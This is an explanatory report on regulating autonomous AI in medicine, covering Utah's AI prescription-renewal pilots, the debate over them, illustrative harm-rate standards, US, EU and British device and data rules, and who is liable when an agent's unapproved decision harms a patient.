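In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after launch. Utah has since started one, but as of November it relied on ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. Their findings will be more informative than Doctronic's own if they review cases from every group of medicines, including cases where the first physician agreed with the AI.

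### Should the pilot go ahead?

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories had learned of the programme only after it went live. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' situations have often changed after six months: "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it’s appropriate now."

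The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. This reasonably answers the demand for immediate suspension, since phase one requires a physician's approval in addition to the AI's questions. It does not answer the board's deeper objection to the later phases, when nobody approves a renewal in advance.

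The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, focused on those later phases in a letter of 25 June. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe to use independently. The college wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or works less well for disadvantaged groups. It opposes any move to autonomous renewals until that evidence is available.

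Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Oskowitz, reply that critics are comparing the AI with an ideal doctor. In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, they write that "the status quo is the biggest risk" because 125,000 people die each year after not taking their medicines as prescribed. According to the company's proposal, many patients wait weeks for an appointment, and all but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary care physicians. The founders promise to prove that the system deserves full autonomy.

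The founders are right to compare the service with the care patients actually get. They state in their proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and if that is common, the AI's questions could be more thorough than current practice. But the death toll is much higher than the number of deaths the service could prevent. Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and he includes patients who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal does not help. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

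Physicians also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, and an instant renewal removes that prompt. Utah limits this problem by requiring a visit, in person or by telehealth, after a set number of renewals. A trial, unlike a count of how often physicians agree with the AI, could show whether patients gain more from uninterrupted treatment than they lose from missed checks. It would offer the service to a random half of eligible patients and compare missed doses, blood pressure and hospital admissions between the two groups.

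Outside security testers found potential weaknesses that a deliberate attacker might exploit, but the state judged that the pilot's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

The dispute has changed how Utah supervises such projects. When the Associated Press published *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) in July, a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot. The licensing board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

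### Utah's other pilots

Utah's earlier agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions, according to the National Law Review. Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, now have agreements for prescription renewals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three new health pilots in October 2026. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes projects in renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth. The office has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools, according to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026).

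Nolla Health's acne pilot gives AI a larger role than Doctronic's does because the system diagnoses patients and starts treatment. Its limits are much narrower, however: it can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as azelaic acid, and must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. A wrong cream is usually easy to stop, so it does less harm than a wrong heart drug.

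The state has also set stricter conditions for it. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and never miss a fixed exclusion rule across hundreds of cases. Reviewers then check prescriptions weekly, and later at least 10% of them each month. A severe adverse event returns the whole system to full physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also provides for outside auditors. Doctronic's first-phase results relied on one company physician per renewal, with a second only after a disagreement, so the newer design should produce more trustworthy evidence.

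On 24 November the office published a draft law that would make some of these distinctions permanent. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that, under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, and can change or reject it. A review does not qualify if it covers only a sample, happens afterwards, lets an action proceed unless someone stops it, or gives the clinician too many outputs to judge properly.

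By that definition, the physicians' review in phase one of Doctronic's pilot could qualify as meaningful if they have enough time and information, but the review in phases two and three could not. Systems that act before a clinician's review would be legal only under a sandbox agreement. The office can currently grant an agreement of up to 12 months and extend it twice. Unless the state also changes those limits, a fully autonomous renewal service could operate in Utah for three years at most.

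## How reliable is reliable enough, and who is responsible

Utah judges its prescribing systems mainly by how often physicians agree with them. Agreement doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable, because physicians make mistakes too and some patients have no physician. A regulator could instead require an agent to be no worse than the average clinician, no worse than the best available care, or better than the care patients would otherwise get. It could also set an absolute limit on serious harm.

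### Four standards applied to one agent

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agent treats suspected kidney infections in a remote county, and 45 of every 10,000 patients suffer serious harm that better care would have prevented. The rates for the five doctors in the nearest town are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 160 per 10,000, an average of 60. A specialist team would reduce the rate to 15. Most people in the county wait two days for an appointment, and 200 per 10,000 of those who wait suffer serious harm. The regulator has set an absolute limit of 30 per 10,000.

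| Standard | Serious harms allowed per 10,000 patients | Result for the agent (45) |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the average clinician | 60 | Pass |
| No worse than the best available care | 15 | Fail |
| Better than the care patients would otherwise get | Under 200 | Pass |
| Absolute limit on serious harm | 30 | Fail |

In a city where every patient could see the specialist team the same day, the agent would also do worse than the care patients would otherwise get.

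"Average" is ambiguous too. The mean of 60 is high because one doctor does very badly. The median doctor harms 40, so the agent beats the mean but is worse than three of the five doctors. The FDA raised this issue in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the agency suggests comparing a system with a median clinician or with the consensus of an expert panel. It also asks whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists.

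Whichever clinicians the FDA chooses, it needs to know how often they make mistakes. Ezekiel Emanuel, who argues for autonomous AI, acknowledges in an interview (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*) that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. Small differences in harm rates are also hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 45 and 60 harms per 10,000, a trial would need about 36,000 patients in each group, compared with only about 800 in each group for the difference between 45 and 200.

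### Arguments about the standards

Access is the main argument for comparing an agent with the care patients would otherwise get. If the regulator enforced its limit of 30, it would ban the agent, and 155 more patients per 10,000 would suffer serious harm. In a county with 1,000 such patients a year, 15 or 16 more would suffer serious harm for each year of delay.

In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Alon Bergman argues that AI can't close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians by helping existing clinicians. Agents that handle some care on their own, Bergman says, do add capacity.

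But this standard is most lenient where care is worst. In our county, it would allow an agent that harmed 190 patients per 10,000. Approving such an agent could also make poor care permanent if the county stopped looking for a doctor. Time-limited permission would help, because the regulator could repeat the comparison when the alternatives improve.

In JAMA in April 2026, Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing AI systems for limited terms. A system would first have to match the median human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, then treat a set number of patients under supervision. It would then receive a licence for a defined range of tasks, renewable every year or two. The exam would exclude few current models, since GPT-5 already scored 96% on similar questions, so the supervised period would be the main test.

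Requiring the best available care protects patients from a second-rate service. Wachter expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and three co-authors dispute this in their August JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* If they are right, requiring the best available care would eventually count against involving a physician in tasks such as diagnosis. For now, the objection is that the standard is too strict, since all five doctors in the example would fail it.

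The average clinician is an attractive standard because society already accepts that level of risk, but a fault in an agent can affect many more patients at once. Suppose an agent treats 2,000 patients a day nationwide, and a faulty update raises its rate of serious harm from 45 to 100 per 10,000 patients. If nobody notices for a week, 77 more patients are seriously harmed. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day and got worse by the same amount would be expected to harm fewer than one additional patient in that week. However, one correction repairs the agent everywhere, which is much faster than retraining thousands of doctors. Scale is therefore a reason to monitor agents closely and set in advance the point at which they stop, more than a reason to reject them.

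Agents also make unfamiliar errors. A pharmacist knows that doctors sometimes misplace a decimal point, but may not suspect that an agent took an empty allergy list as proof of no allergy. If later checks catch fewer of an agent's errors than a doctor's, the same error rate leads to more harm. A fair comparison between agents and doctors should therefore count harm to patients after the usual checks. Emanuel told Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. That preference is a weak reason to accept more deaths in total, though a regulator who ignores it may lose public support.

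An absolute limit avoids arguments about which doctors to use for comparison, and it protects patients in places where ordinary care is dangerous. However, someone has to choose the number. If the limit is stricter than the available care could meet, it may rule out an agent that would still be safer than that care.

### Fair treatment and consent

An agent can meet any of these standards on average and still fail a particular group. Suppose 10% of patients speak little English. The agent harms 135 per 10,000 of these patients and 35 per 10,000 of everyone else, for an overall rate of 45. Doctors harm 78 per 10,000 of the first group and 58 per 10,000 of the second, for an overall rate of 60. Replacing the doctors with the agent would reduce total harm but increase harm to patients who speak little English by 73%.

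A regulator could require the agent to meet the standard in every sizeable group, but verifying this takes many more patients. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 300 error-free cases from each group, so a developer has to test about 3,000 patients to cover a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Most researchers don't check whether performance differs between groups. In a 2025 review of more than 500 medical AI studies by Bedi and colleagues, which Handler cites, about 16% assessed fairness, bias or toxicity, and only 5% used real patient data.

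Consent is a separate condition, because some patients will want a human to decide even if the agent is safer. At an FDA advisory meeting covered by MedTech Dive, a speaker for patients cited a survey in which about 91% wanted to know if AI was involved in their care. But telling patients about the agent doesn't give them a choice. A patient whose only alternative is a two-day wait is under pressure to accept, and one confused by sepsis may be unable to choose at all. In an emergency, doctors can treat unconscious patients on the assumption that the patients would consent. That assumption is harder to defend for an agent the patient may never have heard of, so a hospital should have a clinician take over where it can.

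### Grading risk one action at a time

A single harm rate for the whole agent also mixes very different actions. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer lists the ways its device could hurt someone, estimates the probability and severity of each, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. The manufacturer can split the probability into the chance that something goes wrong and the chance that this causes harm.

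The table does this for three decisions about the 68-year-old with the kidney infection. The agent makes each decision correctly 98% of the time, which means 200 errors per 10,000 decisions. The other figures are invented.

| Error | Chance that the error causes the harm | Harms per 10,000 decisions | Limit per 10,000 | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic course too long, causing mild diarrhoea | 5% | 10 | 100 | 80% |
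| Penicillin despite a past reaction, causing a severe allergic reaction | 5% | 10 | 5 | 99% |
| Septic patient sent home, causing death | 10% | 20 | 1 | 99.9% |

An accuracy of 98% is more than enough for deciding the length of the course but far too low for deciding to send a patient home. The accuracy needed is 1 minus the ratio of the limit to the number of harms that 10,000 errors would cause. For the septic patient, that is 1 − 1/1,000, or 99.9%.

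Autonomy raises the chance that an error causes harm. If a clinician reviewed every discharge and caught 60% of the errors, that chance would fall from 10% to 4%, and deaths would fall from 20 to 8. The FDA's discussion paper proposes a grid based on a similar idea. One axis shows how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting with no supervision, and the other shows how bad the consequences of an incorrect output could be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares these axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971.

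Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two of the agency's examples of fully autonomous software: one prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, and the other starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The first carries less risk only because its mistakes have less serious consequences.

ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Manufacturers should first make the design safer, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last. For our patient, the safest design gives the agent no power to discharge anyone with possible sepsis. A rule that blocks the discharge is the next best option, and a note in the user manual is the weakest. But manufacturers set the limits on acceptable risk under the standard, so a regulator that wants an absolute limit on deaths has to set one.

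### American rules

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
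3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for the advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An autonomous clinical agent fails the last two criteria because it acts without a professional considering its advice. It is therefore a device, so the ADVOCATE agents need FDA authorisation. Utah's exemption covers only state rules and can't waive federal device law.

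In January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* relaxed the agency's approach to software that advises professionals. Software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion. But the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

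In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) give examples close to our patient's case. The FDA does not enforce device rules for a program that suggests a specific antibiotic to a doctor based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A program that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm remains a device. So does one that calculates insulin doses for patients, since no professional is involved.

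The boundary is unclear in harder cases. The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026). NICE and the IDSA prefer different drugs for a kidney infection, so more than one may be appropriate for our patient. A program that named only one could then fall under device rules. Possible sepsis also makes the decision urgent. The FDA considers urgency under the fourth criterion because automation bias increases when a doctor has little time to think.

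The agency has no separate rules for generative AI yet, and the August paper is explicitly not guidance. It suggests testing the finished product instead of the language model alone. The tests would include safety, calibration, consistency across repeated runs and performance in different groups. The FDA would also count needless escalation as harm, so an agent couldn't pass by sending every patient to the emergency department. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't specify how much evidence each position on the grid would require.

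The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that has campaigned for this trade, argues that a study before approval tests only one version of a product, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument where harm is slow and reversible, as with an antibiotic course that is too long, but for deaths from missed sepsis, monitoring detects the problem only after patients have died. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

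Agents also change after approval. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices among the agency's priorities.

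These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining on newer records. They are harder to write when another company supplies the language model, because nobody can describe a replacement that doesn't exist yet. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates. A contract that keeps the old version running until the manufacturer has tested the new one would solve much of the problem.

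The FDA may issue more guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities include final guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and draft guidance on generative AI.

Authorising software as a device doesn't settle whether it may practise medicine, which the states regulate. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a federal bill discussed in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025), would let AI prescribe without human sign-off. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model state bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would license AI services according to their role and the seriousness of the condition. Bergman would rather have Congress create a federal office to certify clinical competence, so that an agent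 doesn't face a different test in each state.

### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the decisions it informs, and software belongs in class III, the highest-risk class, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An agent that decides whether a patient with possible sepsis goes home would probably be in this class. An independent certification body must assess all but the lowest-risk software, and the manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

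The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need such an assessment. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. For medical systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it doesn't ban autonomous agents. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and the provider must state the level in the instructions.

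A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, device law is the main safeguard for an agent that treats patients.

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they significantly affect a person. When such a decision uses health data, the organisation needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The human involvement has to be meaningful, so a hospital can't avoid these rules by having someone click "approve" without reviewing the decision.

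Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain still applies its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which put much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The regulator, the MHRA, says it intends to move more software into higher classes. It runs a sandbox for AI devices and in 2025 set up a national commission to recommend a new framework. In England, health service standards require both the developer and the organisation using the software to document how they manage clinical risks. Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in 2025 but kept strict conditions for those that use health data.

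### Who is liable when nobody approved the decision

Suppose the agent sends the 68-year-old home with sepsis, no clinician has approved the discharge, and the patient dies. Under American law, the family could consider claims against several parties.

| Party | Likely basis for a claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The product was defective, or the company tested it carelessly | The court may not treat software as a product |
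| Hospital | It chose, tested or monitored the agent carelessly | The family must show what a careful hospital would have done |
| Supervising physician | Supervision fell below the standard of a competent colleague | The physician made no decision about this patient |
| Malpractice insurer | It pays for the hospital or physician it covers | The policy may exclude decisions made by software |

The physician's responsibility depends on what supervision involved. A physician who ignored an alert about the patient is much easier to blame than one whose job was to audit a random sample of cases a month later. As the AI's autonomy increases, the physician has less control, and the case against the developer and the hospital becomes more important.

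Courts have given little guidance so far. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving software and found that plaintiffs may struggle even to bring a claim under traditional product law. One obstacle is that they have to identify a defect in a system that is hard to inspect. An agent's log of searches and orders could help, if the hospital keeps it and the plaintiffs can obtain it.

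Courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly if it only informs or advises, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. That may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of a chatbot over her son's death, and a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims based on the chatbot's design to proceed (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The ruling came early in the case, didn't decide whether the design was defective, and didn't concern medical software. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI by statute, according to McCarty's *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* (2026).

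Two lawsuits filed in 2026 concern medical advice more directly. In July a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) and Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In the other, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Both suits accuse the company of practising medicine without a licence. These are allegations. A general chatbot also differs from an agent that a hospital has authorised to act, but the rulings could affect both kinds of system.

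FDA approval can also protect a developer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state claims over the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the agency's strictest review. Devices that reach the market by an easier route, because they resemble an existing product, generally don't get this protection. Patients therefore have fewer legal remedies when a device has passed the strictest review, although that review also gives them better evidence about the device before it is used.

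Contracts can shift the cost between companies, and Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault When AI Fails in Health Care?* advises hospitals to negotiate terms that make developers bear a fair share of it. It also warns that patients who weren't properly told about the AI may add a claim for lack of informed consent. If a hospital accepts all the liability for an agent it can't inspect, it takes on a risk that only the developer can reduce. The developer should therefore bear at least the cost of faults in the model and its updates.

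The EU is about to make it easier to bring claims against developers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. Developers are also liable for defects that their own updates introduce. In Britain, it is still unclear whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied on its own. An NHS patient would normally sue the hospital trust for negligence, and the state-backed indemnity scheme would pay if the claim succeeded.
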